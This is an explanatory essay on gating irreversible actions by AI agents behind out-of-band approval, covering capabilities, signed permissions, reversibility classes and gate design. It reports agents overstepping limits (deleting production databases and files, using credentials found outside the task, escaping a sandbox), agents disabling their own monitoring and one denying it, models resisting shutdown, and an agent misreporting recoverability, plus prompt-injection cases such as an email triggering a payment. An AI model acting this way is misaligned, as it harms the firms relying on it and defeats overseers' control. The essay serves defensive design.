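# Out-of-band confirmation for irreversible actions taken by AI agents: signed policy capabilities, attested consoles and hardware confirm lines

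## What an agent does when it acts, and what authority means in a computer

Out-of-band confirmation limits what an AI agent can do with its access. The agent may request a payment, a deletion or a message to a customer, but the request has no effect until approval arrives from a source the agent can neither reach nor imitate. Separate approval channels and limits on programs' permissions both predate AI agents. Banks have sent codes to customers' phones for years, and operating-system designers have argued since the 1960s about how a program should hold permission to do something.

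"Agent" here means an AI model that acts through software tools, together with the program that runs it. An effect is a change that a tool makes outside the agent. An effect is irreversible if the system that caused it cannot undo it by itself.

An imaginary small firm has an operations agent that restarts servers, pays supplier invoices and deletes old storage to keep the hosting bill down. One morning the agent has to restart a web server, pay a $4,800 invoice and delete the last backup of a storage volume. The restart interrupts customers' service for a minute. The payment is harder to reverse because the firm's software cannot pull money out of a supplier's account, so somebody would have to ask the supplier or the bank to return it. Once the backup is deleted, the firm has nothing left to restore the volume from.

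### From the model's text to the bank

In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) distinguish the model, the harness and the environment, and the invoice passes through all three. The harness is the program around the model that assembles its input, offers it tools and handles credentials. The environment is where actions have their consequences.

1. The harness sends the model the task, the text of the invoice and a list of tools. Each entry on the list gives a tool's name, a description and the arguments it takes. One tool is `pay_invoice`, which takes a supplier, an account number and an amount.
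2. The model outputs a tool call, a structured piece of text that names `pay_invoice` and fills in the arguments, including the amount of 4800.
3. The harness reads the call and runs the matching function. The function adds a credential, here a secret key that the bank issued to the firm, and sends the request to the bank's payment service.
4. The payment service checks the key and the form of the request, then moves the money. This is the effect.
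5. The harness passes the bank's reply back to the model as more text, and the model either makes another call or stops.

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, developer documentation for the Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same process, in which the application runs the code. Anthropic's own servers run a few tools, such as web search, but in every case an ordinary program reads the model's text and carries out the action.

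So the text has no power until the harness adds the key at step 3, and the bank acts on any well-formed request that carries that key. A model can reason well and have no authority to act, as Zhu and Cai point out, while a weak model can hold broad credentials. Authority is whatever the acting component checks before it acts, such as a key, a token or a signed statement. The bank checks a key that the harness always supplies, so it can't tell whether the owner wanted this payment, the model misread the invoice, or a stranger sent a false one.

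Out-of-band designs put a gate at this point. The gate is a component outside the agent that carries out an effect only when it receives valid authority. The approver is the person whose decision the gate waits for.

### Ambient authority and capabilities

Most programs get their authority by running under somebody's account. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls this ambient authority, meaning authority that a program exercises without having to select it. The paper compares it to a world with doors but no keys, where each door opens automatically for anyone allowed through. On Unix, for example, a program presents no credential when it asks to open a file. The request succeeds or fails depending on whose account the program runs under.

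Suppose the firm runs its agent under the system administrator's account and gives it a tool for typing commands. A command to delete the last backup will then succeed, because the administrator is allowed to delete backups. The bank key is probably in a settings file that the same account can read. If so, the agent could use the key to contact the bank directly, bypassing `pay_invoice` and any spending limit in it.

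The alternative is a capability, a limited permission that a program holds and must present. *Early Capability Architectures*, a book chapter on the first machines of this kind, traces the word to Dennis and Van Horn of MIT, who introduced it in 1966 in a design for a computer shared by many users. Each running program had a list of capabilities. Every entry named one object, such as a stretch of memory, and the permitted kinds of access (read, write, execute). To use an object, the program had to point to its entry. A program could start a subordinate program with an empty list, and could copy entries into that list only from its own.

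That last rule separates using or passing on authority from minting it, which means creating new valid authority. A program that can mint has no real limit on its authority. The designers of a machine that the University of Chicago began in 1967 kept capabilities apart from ordinary data so that users could not fabricate one by writing the right bits into memory. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) applies the same principles to AI agents. Zhang's program, PunkGo, rejects any action outside an agent's declared list and lets an agent delegate only a subset of the permissions it holds.

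### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* illustrates what ambient authority can lead to with a story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable form, recorded usage statistics in a file in its home directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to files there. The same directory held the company's billing records. When a user ran the compiler and entered the name of the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the compiler overwrote the billing records.

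No line of the compiler's code was wrong. Hardy argues that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its own permission and that of whoever had started it, and could not specify which one to use for which file. Checking the file name would not have helped much, since there were other sensitive files in the directory and a user might have a legitimate reason to write there. The staff added a command for switching between the two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Capabilities avoid the problem because the user gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and a user who has no capability for the billing file cannot give the compiler one.

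The problem recurs in AI agents, and prompt injection makes it worse. In prompt injection, someone puts text in something a model will read, such as an email, a web page or a tool's reply, so that the model treats the text as an instruction. This works because the model takes in its owner's instructions and the material it is working on together, with no reliable boundary between them.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a case close to the firm's own. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text requesting a payment, and the agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the job was read-only. The finance agent's tool has a valid credential, so the payment goes through. The service that receives the call can authenticate the caller, but it cannot determine that a sentence in an email prompted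 the payment. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) summarises the situation: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." This can also happen without an outside attacker. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an employee with no access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary, and the agent, which does have access, fetches the list.

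Capabilities help less here than they helped Hardy, because the compiler's programmers could decide once, in code, which capability went with which output. A language model makes that choice again each time, influenced by everything it has just read, including the stranger's invoice. If the firm's agent holds a capability to pay listed suppliers up to $5,000, an injected instruction can still cause a wrong payment within those limits, but not one of $50,000. Such limits are useful for payments but can't protect the last backup, which a single permitted deletion would destroy, so the case for asking somebody first is much stronger there.

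### Hashes, signatures and the other parts

A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. A public formula, such as SHA-256, turns a record of any length into a fixed number of bits, and the same record always gives the same bits. Changing $4,800 to $4,900 in the record produces a hash that looks entirely different. Systems that use hashes assume that nobody can find two records with the same hash, so a hash can identify one exact action. Both sides have to write the action down identically, since even an extra space changes the hash. Zhang's program therefore puts the details of each action into a standard form before hashing them.

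A digital signature depends on a pair of matching keys. The signer keeps one private and publishes the other. The private key produces a signature on a record, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature came from that private key and that the record has not changed since. The signature does not prove that the signer read the record. Signatures let a capability travel between computers that don't share an operating system. In SPKI, a scheme that Miller and colleagues discuss, a permission is a signed certificate that names a resource and a kind of access. Any alteration to the certificate makes the signature invalid, but a copy remains valid, and the holder can give one to anyone.

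A nonce is a number that a system uses only once. Suppose the owner of the firm signs an approval for the $4,800 payment and the agent keeps a copy. That copy will look just as valid next month. The gate can prevent its reuse by putting a fresh random number in each request, requiring the same number in the signed answer, and rejecting that number from then on. Login codes follow a similar rule. The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from NIST, the US standards institute, require a system that checks codes sent to a phone to accept each code only once, and only within ten minutes.

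A secure chip is a small, separate processor that creates private keys and never releases them. Other software can only send it a record and get a signature back. Data centres use large versions called hardware security modules, and many PCs contain a trusted platform module. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* gives both as examples of places to keep the secret that protects a store of passwords. The chip prevents theft of the key but not misuse. If the agent can send records to the chip and the chip requires nothing else before signing, it will sign whatever the agent sends.

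Attestation is signed evidence, rooted in hardware, of what software a device runs or where it keeps a key. Typically, the manufacturer builds a signing key into a secure chip in the device. The chip uses this key to sign a report that contains, for example, hashes of the software the device loaded at startup. A recipient that trusts the manufacturer compares these hashes with those of the software it accepts.

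### What "out-of-band" means

In SP 800-63B-4, NIST defines an out-of-band authenticator as a physical device with its own address and a secure link to the verifier, the system that checks a person's identity. This link must be separate from the channel the person is using to log in. The device is usually a phone, and the person logging in possesses and controls it. Both channels may end on the same device if it leaks nothing from one to the other without that person's participation. NIST rules out email, partly because a password alone may be enough to read it.

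These rules are for logins, where the usual adversary is a stranger on another computer. An agent may be running on the approver's own computer, with access to the approver's accounts, so "out-of-band" needs a stricter meaning here. A channel is out-of-band if the agent cannot read it, write to it or imitate it, depending on what the design requires. A channel that carries a secret code must be unreadable to the agent, but one that carries signed approvals can be public if the agent cannot forge a signature. For logins, NIST accepts a method in which a code arrives on the phone and the user types it into the computer. Any agent that controls that computer then gets the code.

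Many agent programs already pause before a risky step and show a prompt in their own window with a button to allow it. This catches honest mistakes, and it works as long as the harness runs as written and the model cannot alter it. But it is not out-of-band, because the harness that draws the window is part of the agent. A compromised harness can show the approver one payment and send the bank another, or send the approval without a click. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) proves that if everything the human sends passes through a platform that the agent controls, the service at the other end cannot distinguish the human's approval from the agent's, and some trusted entity outside the agent's control is necessary.

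Kwak (2026), writing in *Out-of-band approval* for a company that sells access controls, argues that an agent whose credential can both make and approve a request has in effect approved itself. The company's product blocks all approvals from the kinds of credential that agents use. Kwak concedes that this is weaker than NIST's definition, because it separates classes of credential rather than hardware, and that it fails if a user gives the agent a logged-in browser session.

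Authority that meets the stricter test can come from three sources, none of which has a settled name in the industry. A signed policy capability is a signed, limited permission, issued before the agent asks, for a class of actions such as payments to listed suppliers up to a set amount. An attested console is a separate device on which the approver sees and answers requests. It proves to the gate what software it runs. A hardware confirm line is a physical input, such as a button or a key switch, whose signal reaches the gate without passing through any software the agent could control.

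## The case for keeping irreversible authority away from the agent, and the case against

Signed permissions, separate consoles and wired buttons all cost money and slow work down, so a firm needs a reason to want any of them. The usual argument has four premises:

1. Agents sometimes attempt acts that nobody wanted, through error, manipulation or misalignment (a model pursuing something other than what its developers and users intend).
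2. Written instructions make such acts rarer but do not prevent them.
3. An agent can use any authority it can reach.
4. An irreversible act leaves no later chance to correct the mistake.

If all four are true, the authority for an irreversible act should come from somewhere the agent cannot reach. People disagree mostly about how often agents go wrong and whether a cheaper safeguard would work as well.

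### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software car-rental firms use for reservations and payments. The founder of PocketOS published an account the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*), and Railway, which hosted the database, later published its own (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

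They agree on how it happened. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It needed a token, a string that Railway's servers accept as proof of permission, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then used a single request to Railway's API, the interface other programs use, to delete a volume that held production data. Crane says it took nine seconds.

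Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and complains that nobody could limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, down to a single project and environment, and that this one had account-wide scope, the broadest available. He also concedes that Railway's token page did not make the right choice obvious. Railway seems to be right about environments. But Crane's complaint about operations appears to stand, because the scopes Railway lists, apart from the permissions it offers to third-party apps, limit where a token works and not what it can do there.

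Railway kept the volume's backups in the volume itself, and Crane believed they had been deleted too. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy and spent Saturday helping customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the database, two days after the deletion according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026), and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back. The lasting damage was therefore a weekend of disruption for PocketOS and its customers. The founder's post suggests much greater damage because it went out before the recovery.

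### Agents attempt things nobody wanted

PocketOS lost its database without any attacker. Cyera, a company that sells data security, counts 188 such cases in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*. These cases show that it happens, but we can't calculate a rate without the total number of tasks, and agents complete an enormous number without trouble.

In October 2026, an agent doing ordinary work deleted the finished season of the Swedish edition of *The Challenge*, a competition show, weeks before its release. Tom's Hardware, in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, relays the newspaper Aftonbladet's report that the agent had access to the production server. The backup system had failed, so the editors have to recut the season from the raw footage, which survived. TV4, the channel that commissioned the show, blames "the human factor" and not AI. That is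 partly fair, since people decided what the agent could access.

On 4 November, William Baude, a law professor in Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. The files were recovered because Dropbox, a file-storage service, had kept earlier versions that Claude could not reach, according to Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*. Some other stories are less well supported. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* describes the deletion of 48,218 files in 103 seconds, but that account relies on a Reddit post that is no longer online.

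Misalignment is harder to establish than error, but developers now report it. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI at first treated this mainly as a security problem, but in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* it attributes the intrusion to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". In a July test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities and submitted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, conduct that Anthropic described as "severe" (Arghire 2026, *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*).

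### Instructions are open to interpretation

PocketOS had given its agent rules. Asked afterwards to explain itself, the agent quoted one, "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands", with an exception for commands the user explicitly requests, and wrote that it had violated every principle it was given. Crane calls this a confession, which somewhat overstates it, because text a model writes on request after the event is not a reliable record of why the deletion happened. The rule also mentions only commands for git, a tool for managing versions of code, whereas the deletion was a request to a hosting company's API. Most human engineers would have seen that the rule was meant to prevent this kind of damage too, but the agent apparently applied it that broadly only in hindsight.

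In two cases at OpenAI, by contrast, agents read too much into an instruction. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes an agent that was making a repair on 3 October. It had been told earlier not to send messages during a search of the company's chat history, and it treated this as a reason to switch off automatic alerts to the security team. Three days later OpenAI discovered that another agent, assigned to migrate a program, had removed the program's monitor to match a reference version and then denied doing so. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards and took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI thinks this could be "benign" over-persistence but has no satisfying explanation. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company had also seen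 several other agents launch software with monitoring switched off.

An agent can disobey even an explicit instruction that directly addresses the action it is taking. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (Dobrin and Chmiel, 2026) cites 2025 tests by Palisade Research in which reasoning models sometimes disabled a shutdown script despite instructions to allow the shutdown.

One fair objection is that employees also work under instructions, and firms still give them keys. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, replies that an employee's discretion is limited by other restraints, such as supervision, professional duty and the risk of losing a job or a reputation. A bookkeeper who has the bank password and receives a strange invoice has reasons to hesitate even without a written rule. Some of these restraints can be translated into software (separation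 of duties can become independent approval), but an agent has no career to protect.

### What an agent can reach

A firm usually thinks about the access it has given an agent. PocketOS had never decided to give its agent the token, but the token was on the same disk.

Anthropic has measured how often its models take such opportunities. It put them in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated environment meant to confine a program) and counted the scenarios in which a model used credentials or files from outside. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports rates of 39% for Claude Mythos 5, 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. These rates show how much models differ in their readiness to use access that somebody has left open, but they are not error rates for everyday work, because Anthropic had weakened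 the sandbox.

An approval step offers no protection if the agent can complete it. Breckenridge and colleagues found that manipulated agents got past existing approval steps with most of the ten models tested, but never with the Claude models. That result counts in Claude's favor, but PocketOS was also running a Claude model, and a model that resists a stranger's instructions can still make a bad decision of its own.

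The same point counts against some of the remedies in Crane's post. Crane calls for confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, and suggests confirming by typing the volume's name, by text message or by email. An agent can type the name as easily as a person can. Email works only if the agent cannot read the inbox, and many people give their agents access to their inboxes.

### No later chance to correct

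Most mistakes at work are tolerable because somebody notices and fixes them. Whether a mistake can be fixed may depend on small details of a system. Anyone who deleted a PocketOS volume from Railway's web dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it, while the same deletion through the API took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

A delay helps only if someone reviews the action in time. In October 2026, OpenAI reported two incidents that it rated critical but had not discovered or disclosed until months later (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). A two-day undo window does not help with a mistake that stays hidden for months.

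The four premises give a company reason to keep irreversible authority out of its agent's reach. They do not require a person to approve each act, although people sometimes conclude that they do. For example, the company could forbid its agent from ever deleting a last backup. Confirmation is useful when the company wants some of these acts to happen but cannot list in advance which ones.

### Four properties of an authorisation layer

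Dobrin and Chmiel, who work at the AI company ARYA Labs, list four properties of a control that an agent cannot bypass. They hold that each is necessary and none is enough alone.

- **Process separation.** The control runs as a separate process. The agent can read its interface but cannot write to its code, settings or stored data.
- **Enforcement before the act, on the only path.** Every consequential action passes through the control before it takes effect, and there is no other route.
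- **Failing closed.** To fail closed is to refuse the action when authority is missing, late or unreadable. In this design the agent also refuses to start without the control, and stops acting if the control disappears.
- **Signed evidence held outside.** Each allowed action adds an entry to a log that outsiders can verify, signed with a key that the control itself does not hold.

Separation is needed because an agent that can run code in the same process as a check can replace the check. The strict requirement is only that the agent can't write to the control, and a separate process is the usual way to ensure this. It fails if both processes run under the administrator's account, since the agent can then edit or stop the control from outside. Separation also limits what the control can inspect. Galileo Agent Control, a rival product that Dobrin and Chmiel criticise, runs its checks inside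 the agent's own process so that it can inspect every step, whereas a gate outside receives only the final request. A firm can reasonably run both kinds of check, as long as it doesn't rely on the agent being unable to disable the inner one.

The "only path" requirement has the best evidence behind it, most of it from Railway. The company's dashboard already had a sound protection against hasty deletion, but the agent used the API, where that protection did not apply. The other three properties, however good, have no effect on a route that bypasses the control.

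The gate needs to fail closed on every request, because otherwise anyone who can crash it, or flood it until it stops answering, can get any action through. It is harder to show that the agent itself needs to stop when the gate is down. If the gate holds the only key to the bank, an agent running without it can plan payments but can't make them. Stopping the agent is a second defence, useful when the firm suspects it has overlooked a path around the gate.

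Unlike the other controls, the signed log doesn't prevent anything. Dobrin and Chmiel write that it closes off the case in which a compromised control starts approving actions that its own policy forbids, but their more detailed description says only that an outsider can recompute what each decision should have been and detect a discrepancy. If the action deleted a backup, the discrepancy comes to light after the backup is gone. The log is still worth having, because it is necessary for discovering a compromised gate before it approves many more actions.

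The authors tested their program, the kernel, on a copy of a production system in which another AI system modifies its own components. They built an adversary that repeatedly tried to rewrite the safety-critical parts. Of 1,000 attempted modifications, the kernel refused all 704 aimed at those parts and allowed the 296 harmless ones. With the operator's kill switch on, it refused 300 more attempts, including harmless ones. The authors say this is evidence about the attacks they tried, not a proof of completeness. They also assumed, without testing it, that the adversary could not read the operator's signing key.

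The source of authority needs at least as much protection as the gate that checks it. PocketOS's agent never had to defeat a control, because it found a valid credential in a file. A gate with all four properties would have accepted a valid signature from an agent that had found the signing key.

### When a confirmation is worth its cost

The objections are easier to judge with a rough formula. Let *p* be the chance that a given request is one nobody wanted, *L* the loss if it goes through, *q* the chance that the approver catches it, and *c* the cost of asking, including the delay. Asking pays when

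*q* × *p* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that one in 1,000 requests to delete the small firm's last backup is wrong, the lost data would cost $60,000 to rebuild, the approver catches half of the bad requests, and each question costs $5 of somebody's time. Asking then saves an average of $30 per request, six times what it costs. For the server restart, where a mistake annoys customers and costs perhaps $50, asking saves 2.5 cents per request at the same rates, far less than the $5 it costs.

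**Newer models err less**, and on these figures that could change the answer. The rate at which models used outside credentials or files fell about thirteenfold between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2. If the firm's error rate fell as much, asking about the backup would save about $2.30 per request, less than the $5 it costs. Anyone who wants to keep the approver has to explain why this improvement isn't enough reason to remove it.

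This is partly because nobody knows whether the improvement carries over from a test to a working firm. Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, and Pogorelec reports that Anthropic thinks this makes behaviour outside tests harder to predict. Mistakes like the one at PocketOS have also continued with later models. Antipov (2026), in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for the test one and destroyed it in July 2026. Continued mistakes don't show that the error rate has stayed the same, because people are giving agents far more to do.

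Attackers are a stronger reason. Once an attacker finds a message that works, they can send it again whenever they choose, so an average error rate means little. Breckenridge and colleagues recommend using the latest models where possible, but they call this "not a solid foundation for security" because new attacks keep appearing. Some losses would also close the firm, and an average over thousands of requests is the wrong way to assess a loss that can happen only once.

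**Backups and undo are cheaper.** This is probably the best objection. PocketOS and Baude both got their files back without an approver. Railway's remedy was to delay deletions, which rarely disrupts normal work. In the formula, undo reduces *L* for every deletion, including those an approver would have approved. A firm that can afford only one should choose undo over confirmation.

A backup helps only if it works, and at the Swedish production the backup system had failed. In the July case the backups saved only part of the data. A backup also has to stay out of the agent's reach, so the firm still has to decide who can delete backups, and its agent's job includes deleting old ones. Backups can't undo payments or sent messages.

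Requiring confirmation can also cause harm by delaying actions. Railway's API deleted things immediately because automated scripts had relied on that behaviour for years, and a script cannot wait for a person to confirm. Dobrin and Chmiel accept that when a control fails closed, an attack on it causes a real outage. Some irreversible actions are also urgent. Restoring an old backup, for example, may be irreversible because it can overwrite whatever newer data is left. On the Saturday after the PocketOS deletion, people were arriving at rental counters to collect cars for which there was no booking, and they would have waited longer if the only person who could approve a restore had been asleep.

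Waiting for a person to confirm does little harm for most of the small firm's irreversible actions. An old backup can take up storage for one more night, and invoices are rarely due within the hour. Urgent actions are a problem for any design that asks a person every time. They are the best argument for signing some permissions in advance, although a mistake that falls within those permissions will then go through.

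**A sandbox may suffice.** If the PocketOS agent had run in an environment without that token file or a connection to Railway, the deletion could not have happened, and nobody would have had to approve anything. A token limited to domain settings would also have prevented it. Restricting access in these ways is the right solution for a coding agent that doesn't need production access.

Sandboxing works less well for an agent whose job is to make payments and delete data. The firm has to leave an opening in the sandbox for payments, and wrong payments can go out through it too. Dobrin and Chmiel treat the gate and the sandbox as complements: the gate controls which actions are permitted, and the sandbox limits the side effects of those actions. Sandboxes can also fail. In one Anthropic test, a configuration error let a Claude model out, and it hacked three real companies (Fadilpašić (2026),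 in *Anthropic reveals Claude AI model hacked three companies during tests*). This is weaker evidence about a bookkeeping agent than about models being tested for hacking skills, but an ordinary firm is at least as likely as Anthropic to get a setting wrong.

People approve actions carelessly. An approver who says yes to everything reduces *q* to zero, so the firm bears the delay and gains only someone to hold responsible. The firm may be worse off than it would be without the confirmation step if it gives the agent wider access because it believes a person is checking. Cryptography doesn't help with this, and Breckenridge and colleagues explicitly exclude rubber-stamping from their analysis.

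The value of *q* depends heavily on how many confirmation requests the approver gets and how unusual the harmful ones look. At PocketOS, nobody received a request. The founder would have found it hard to absent-mindedly approve deleting a production volume during a job on staging, but might well have approved it if it had been the fortieth request of the afternoon. A firm that can't keep the number of requests small should probably spend the money on ways to undo actions and on keys with narrower permissions instead.

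## Deciding which actions are irreversible and holding them back

A gate that stops every request will wear out its approver, so it first has to sort requests by whether their effects can be undone. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) classes an effect as reversible if the runtime, the program that carries out the agent's tool calls, has a recent snapshot of the affected object and can restore it without outside help. All other effects are irreversible. By this test, a database change inside an open transaction is reversible, while sending an email or deleting a file from a remote store that the runtime does not control is irreversible.

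By Metere's test, the PocketOS deletion was irreversible even though the data was restored, because PocketOS could not have recovered it alone. *Revisable by Design* (2026) uses a narrower definition, under which an action is irreversible only if no compensating action exists or the cost of compensating is prohibitive. A gate using that definition would let most refundable payments through. Metere's test is safer for a gate, since whoever has to help with the recovery may refuse or be too slow.

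### Hard cases

Restoring a deleted file exactly takes more than a snapshot. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever restores it must already have the authority to write it back, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed state. Even then, restoring a whole snapshot can erase other people's work, as it did every time in the paper's tests when a colleague edited a file after the agent did. Merging the versions saved the colleague's work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, the software left the file as it was for a person to resolve.

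The undo button in many mail programs works by holding the message for a few seconds before sending it, so a message cancelled in that time was never sent. Once the message has reached the recipient's server, the sender can only ask for it back.

A refundable payment falls between the two categories, and Waghmare and Sufi use five classes partly to make room for such cases:

- **R0:** no effect.
- **R1:** restorable.
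- **R2:** compensable, meaning that a known further action reaches an acceptable state at a limited cost.
- **R3:** hard to recover, for example because a person or an outside process has to help.
- **R4:** irreversible.

A shop that charges a customer can usually issue the refund itself, which fits R2. The small firm paying a supplier has to ask for its money back, which fits R3. Under Metere's test, both the charge and the payment are irreversible.

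A leaked secret is R4, and Waghmare and Sufi allow no exception that would lower a disclosure's class. A firm can replace a leaked password, which limits further damage, but it cannot replace a leaked customer list.

The hardest case is a series of reversible steps that add up to an irreversible one. The hosting company Railway keeps daily backups for six days, according to its *Backups* documentation. Suppose the firm's volume on Railway has only a daily backup schedule, and the agent switches it off on the 1st of the month. Anyone could switch it back on. By the 8th the last backup has expired, and the agent deletes the volume, which Railway keeps for another 48 hours. On the 10th the data is gone, although each step could be undone when the agent took it.

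Small losses can add up too. If each round of payment and refund costs 3% in fees, thirty rounds use up about 60% of the money. *POLAR* (2026), a system that searches for ways to reverse an agent's actions, therefore calculates a cumulative loss for the whole sequence. It also does not count an undo whose conditions no longer hold.

### Why the tool's name does not settle the class

In April 2026, a Railway employee told a customer who had deleted a volume with the `volumeDelete` command that the deletion was permanent, in the support thread *Postgress volume lost*. After the PocketOS incident, Railway (2026) added a delay that made the same command reversible for 48 hours. Replit, which hosts software that people build with its AI agent, keeps deleted databases for seven days. When Palmer (2025) announced this, customers had to ask the support team for a restore, and a self-service button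 was planned. By Metere's test, that button would change the class of the deletion, although the command would stay the same.

Closing a browser tab is an even smaller example. Waghmare and Sufi typed into a plain text box, closed the tab and reopened it. The text came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text typed into a rich-text editor was lost in all three browsers.

The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets developers label tools with hints such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their own classes for 481 tools, and the results differed from their draft labels for 118. The draft labels are not a reliable standard either. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools with an AI's help, only 75 ratings matched the draft. This was partly because the review and the draft made different assumptions about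 who could carry out a recovery and whether outsiders would see the change, which a tool's description doesn't cover.

The people who run the gate know them or can find out, so they should set the classes before the agent starts, and the agent should have no say. In July 2025 a Replit agent erased a live database during a code freeze and told its user that rollback was impossible. UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build* note that the restore worked. This agent overstated the damage, but an agent that has just read an injected instruction could as easily describe a deletion as harmless.

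Asking a second model whether an action is reversible is better than asking the agent, but not by much if the second model sees only the call. In one of *POLAR*'s baselines, a model answers "reversible" or "irreversible" from the tool's name and arguments, which don't show whether a snapshot exists. Metere's runtime has better information. It classes a write as reversible only if it has sent the write through its own buffer, from which it can still discard the change.

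### The gate, step by step

The $4,800 invoice would go through the gate like this:

1. **Intercept.** The harness passes the `pay_invoice` call to the gate. It cannot go to the bank directly, because only the gate has the bank key.
2. **Classify.** The gate looks up the operation, its target and whatever undo is available at that moment. It treats a call it doesn't recognise as irreversible.
3. **Hold.** The gate stores the exact request. Nothing has reached the bank.
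4. **Wait for authority.** The gate waits for a valid permission, an approver's answer or a hardware signal, and refuses the payment if none arrives.
5. **Execute.** The gate checks that the facts behind the approval still hold, notes that it is about to act, and sends the request with the bank key.
6. **Record.** The gate writes down what happened.

Metere's lifecycle for irreversible calls has four states. In *request*, the runtime logs the call, its arguments and the agent's stated reasoning. In *decide*, it asks a "broker" to approve or deny the call, then logs the answer and the broker's identity. The broker can be a person, a remote service, a file of rules that the agent cannot reach, or a default that denies everything. In *execute*, the runtime carries out an approved call and logs success or an error. In *audit*, a shared request number links these records so somebody can trace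 the call later.

If the bank doesn't reply, the gate can't accurately log a success or an error, because the action may still have happened. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a runtime that borrows ideas from operating systems, adds a third result, "unknown". After a crash, it never blindly repeats a call with this result. It requests a receipt from the outside service if the service supports this, and otherwise leaves a person to determine what happened.

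Metere expects people who have to approve every irreversible call to start approving them without checking, and so makes the approval requirement depend on how well somebody has checked the skill the agent is using. A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a kind of task, with a signed list of the permissions it needs.

| Level | What somebody has established | Irreversible calls on the skill's list | Other irreversible calls |
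|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Nothing | A person decides | A person decides |
| Declared | A trusted signer has examined the skill and vouches that it stays within its list | The broker approves automatically and the runtime logs the call | The broker decides and may ask a person |
| Tested | The skill has also passed tests with agents prompted to be destructive | As for declared, but the runtime ends the session if its log and the actual changes disagree | As for declared, with the same check |
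| Formal | A machine-checkable proof shows that the skill stays within its list | As for tested | As for tested |

Metere calls the formal level aspirational. The last column also conflicts with an earlier passage in the paper, where the gate denies any call not on the list.

The bigger problem is that these levels describe only the skill, so a tested skill that may make payments will pay a forged invoice without asking anyone, provided the payment is within its permissions. The third column amounts to permission given in advance, with the risks that go with it. The firm should keep deleting a last backup off every skill's list of permitted actions.

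### Making an effect reversible

A firm can avoid many confirmations by changing what its systems do, most directly by taking a snapshot before the agent acts. Waghmare and Sufi require the system to confirm first that the snapshot exists; otherwise the action returns to its stricter class. The number of confirmations avoided depends on the agent's work. They replayed 1,209 harmless benchmark runs and counted the confirmations the gate would have required. Saving copies before certain file edits reduced that number from 1,904 to 1,903, because hardly any of the actions qualified. A coding agent would probably benefit far more.

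Delayed deletion needs no separate copy, because the system hides the data and destroys it later. It protects the firm only if the agent cannot purge the hidden data on its own. The purge command is itself irreversible, so it should also require out-of-band confirmation.

Staged sending does the same for messages and payments. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combines it with snapshots. While an agent works on a task, Cordon writes file changes to a shadow copy, which looks to the agent like the real files, and puts outgoing messages in an outbox. It then validates the task as a whole, including where the content of each message came from. If the task passes, Cordon applies the changes to the real files and sends the messages. Otherwise, it discards both.

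Checking the whole task can catch problems that checking each call would miss. In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step is reasonable, but together they could leak the key.

Chen and colleagues ran 45 risky workflows. Without protection, the harmful effect went through in all 45. Methods modelled on existing defences stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers built these workflows around the kinds of risk Cordon is designed to catch, so the result is weak evidence of how it would do against attacks designed by others.

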